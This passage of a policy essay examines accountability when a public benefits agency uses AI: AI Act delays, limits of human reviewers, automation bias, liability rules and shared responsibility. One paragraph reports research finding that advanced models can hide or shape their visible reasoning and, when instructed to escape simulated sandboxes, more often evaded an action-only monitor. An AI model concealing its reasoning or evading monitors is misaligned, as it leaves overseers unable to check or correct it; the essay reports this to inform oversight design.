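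The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by the time of the update. The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

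An agency that installs a system in early 2027 can therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly after December 2027. A private company with an old system has no final deadline and must comply only after such a change. This gives suppliers and their customers a reason to describe every update as minor.

### What reviewers can catch

Much of this law depends on a person who checks the machine. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) says that this person would need to understand how the particular system works and why it proposes a decision, and would need the moral and legal knowledge to assess the proposal and enough time to do so. Buddeberg supports such oversight but doubts that organisations can always find people able to provide it. If nobody understands how a system reached its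 result, a reviewer can't justify the result and can at best explain what the organisation was using the system for.

Time alone is a serious obstacle to careful review. If it takes 30 minutes to read a file, reviewing 1,000 demands a week takes 500 hours, or about 14 officials working 35-hour weeks. At 30 seconds a file, one official can approve them all in just over a working day. An agency that bought the system to save on staff will be tempted to choose the 30-second review, and both arrangements would look the same on an organisational chart.

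The AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of this tendency. Awareness may not be enough, however, because a warning doesn't reduce the effort of correcting a mistake, and that effort mattered in the data-labelling experiment. Schmitz and Bryson add that systems that communicate in ordinary language are more likely to sway their users.

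The AI models are also changing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute thinks no other monitoring method can yet fully replace reading models' visible reasoning.

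This matters less for a yes-or-no classifier than for an AI agent that writes to employers and reopens files. The escape tests also involved models instructed to escape, an instruction a benefits agency would be unlikely to give. But the results undermine one quick form of oversight, in which the model writes out its reasons and an official reads those instead of the file. A fluent paragraph about undeclared wages may leave out whatever produced the finding, so the reviewer needs the payslips and the employer's letter.

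An agency could test its reviewers by adding 100 demands it knows to be wrong to the review queue, without sending any of them out, and counting how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 25, they miss about three quarters of such mistakes. The agency could then give reviewers more time or fewer cases, or stop relying on them and spend the money on testing the model. None of the European duties described above requires such a test, even though an overseer can have training, authority and support and still miss most errors.

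### Who pays when the system is wrong

To stop anyone from escaping liability by blaming an algorithm, List would permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for them. Powerful organisations would likewise get a licence to operate only if their procedures made them fit to be held responsible. In both cases, regulators could require assets or insurance to cover fines and compensation.

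No existing system met the first condition when List wrote, so accountability would depend mostly on the transfer of liability. List suggests strict liability, which already exists in industries such as food. The owner or operator would pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody had been careless. A claimant would only have to show that the system had harmed her, which avoids most of the difficulty over what the organisation knew.

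The effect of strict liability on an agency's conduct depends on how much compensation it has to pay. In the earlier example, reading the files cost £750 in officials' time for each person spared a wrong demand, so unless compensation exceeds that, it is cheaper to keep making the mistakes. If only one wronged claimant in three asks for compensation, the amount has to exceed £2,250. A public agency's managers may also care less about these payments than a company's owners would, because the money comes from taxpayers.

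Storrs-Fox would restrict AI agents differently, by requiring them as far as possible to act only as members of groups that also include people. The group could then be culpable for what an AI agent did, if the people in it were in the right positions. Liability transfer can't achieve this, because an insurer can pay for a wrong even if no one was in a position to see that it was wrong. But an organisation could easily satisfy a rule about group membership on paper without putting people in the right positions.

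The EU has moved part of the way towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The claimant could use it if the demand had caused her a medically recognised psychological illness, but not to recover £2,300. A separate proposal on liability for AI might have helped people like her, but Buddeberg notes that it was withdrawn in 2025.

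In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is unclear whether a wrong entry in a benefits file would count as such an action. Developer liability makes sense where only the developer can change the model, but less so where the agency ignored the instructions or removed the reviewers. A law that placed all liability on the developer would give the agency less reason to be careful.

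### Responsibility before anyone has been assigned it

The six arrangements work only once someone notices that a judgement has passed to an AI system. An agency that replaced one official's vote a week might never notice. Buddeberg argues that responsibility must include more than liability for particular harms, and draws on two philosophers who describe a responsibility that people share before anyone divides up the tasks.

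Karl-Otto Apel held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for identifying problems and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. Iris Marion Young, using the example of sweatshop labour, argued that a model of responsibility based only on liability lets people excuse themselves by saying they didn't know, were working for someone else, or had no power over the market. She therefore added a second model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust structure or benefits from it shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns future action and is separate from blame. How much each person should do depends on their position and power. Even the victims share the responsibility, because they know the most about the injustice and have the most reason to fight it.

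On this view, an official in the press office who learns that nobody reads employers' letters ought to raise it, even though that isn't in her job description. Advisers who see the same mistake in ten cases should publish it. The view also covers injustices that won't appear in any contract between an agency and its supplier, such as the low pay and short contracts of the workers who label training data. Buddeberg takes this example from the book *Feeding the Machine*.

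Sharing responsibility risks diffusing it, and Buddeberg concedes that many people seem to act from self-interest rather than justice. It may also seem harsh to give a woman who can't afford food a share of the work of reforming the agency. Young answers that victims often depend on the support of people with more power. Shared responsibility seems most useful for finding where a new duty is needed. Once people know the problem, a named person with a deadline is more likely to fix it.

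### Answering for what one cannot control

Naming people as responsible can be unfair to them. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that we can't punish an autonomous weapon, and that if we hold the officer who ordered its use responsible, he will sometimes answer for actions he had no control over. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the potential casualties or to the officer.

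The stakes at the benefits agency are lower, but its officials could face the same unfairness. Schmitz and Bryson describe a traditional bargain in which public officials accept narrow discretion and in return carry little personal blame as long as they follow the rules. An official who must answer for software she can't change has even less discretion and much more blame. Careful people may refuse the post, and whoever takes it can protect herself by cancelling every doubtful demand, including those for money that people owe.

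Removing personal responsibility would be a mistake too, because managers who risk nothing have less reason to test a system or pay for reviewers. The British rule for senior managers is a sensible compromise, since it bases responsibility on what steps the manager could reasonably have taken. The person named for the agency's model can't guarantee that each finding is right, but she can insist on a contract that allows testing, compare each new version with the one she approved, read the appeal figures, and refuse to run the system without enough reviewers. It is fair to discipline her for neglecting these things if the agency gave her the authority and budget to do them.

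Compensation should not depend on whether an official was negligent. The agency chose to use the system and saves money by it, so it is fair for the agency, but not an employee, to pay for a mistake that nobody could have prevented. A claimant would then sometimes get her money back, with compensation and an apology, and learn that no individual was to blame. She may find that unsatisfying, but it is better than punishing an official who could not have known about the mistake.
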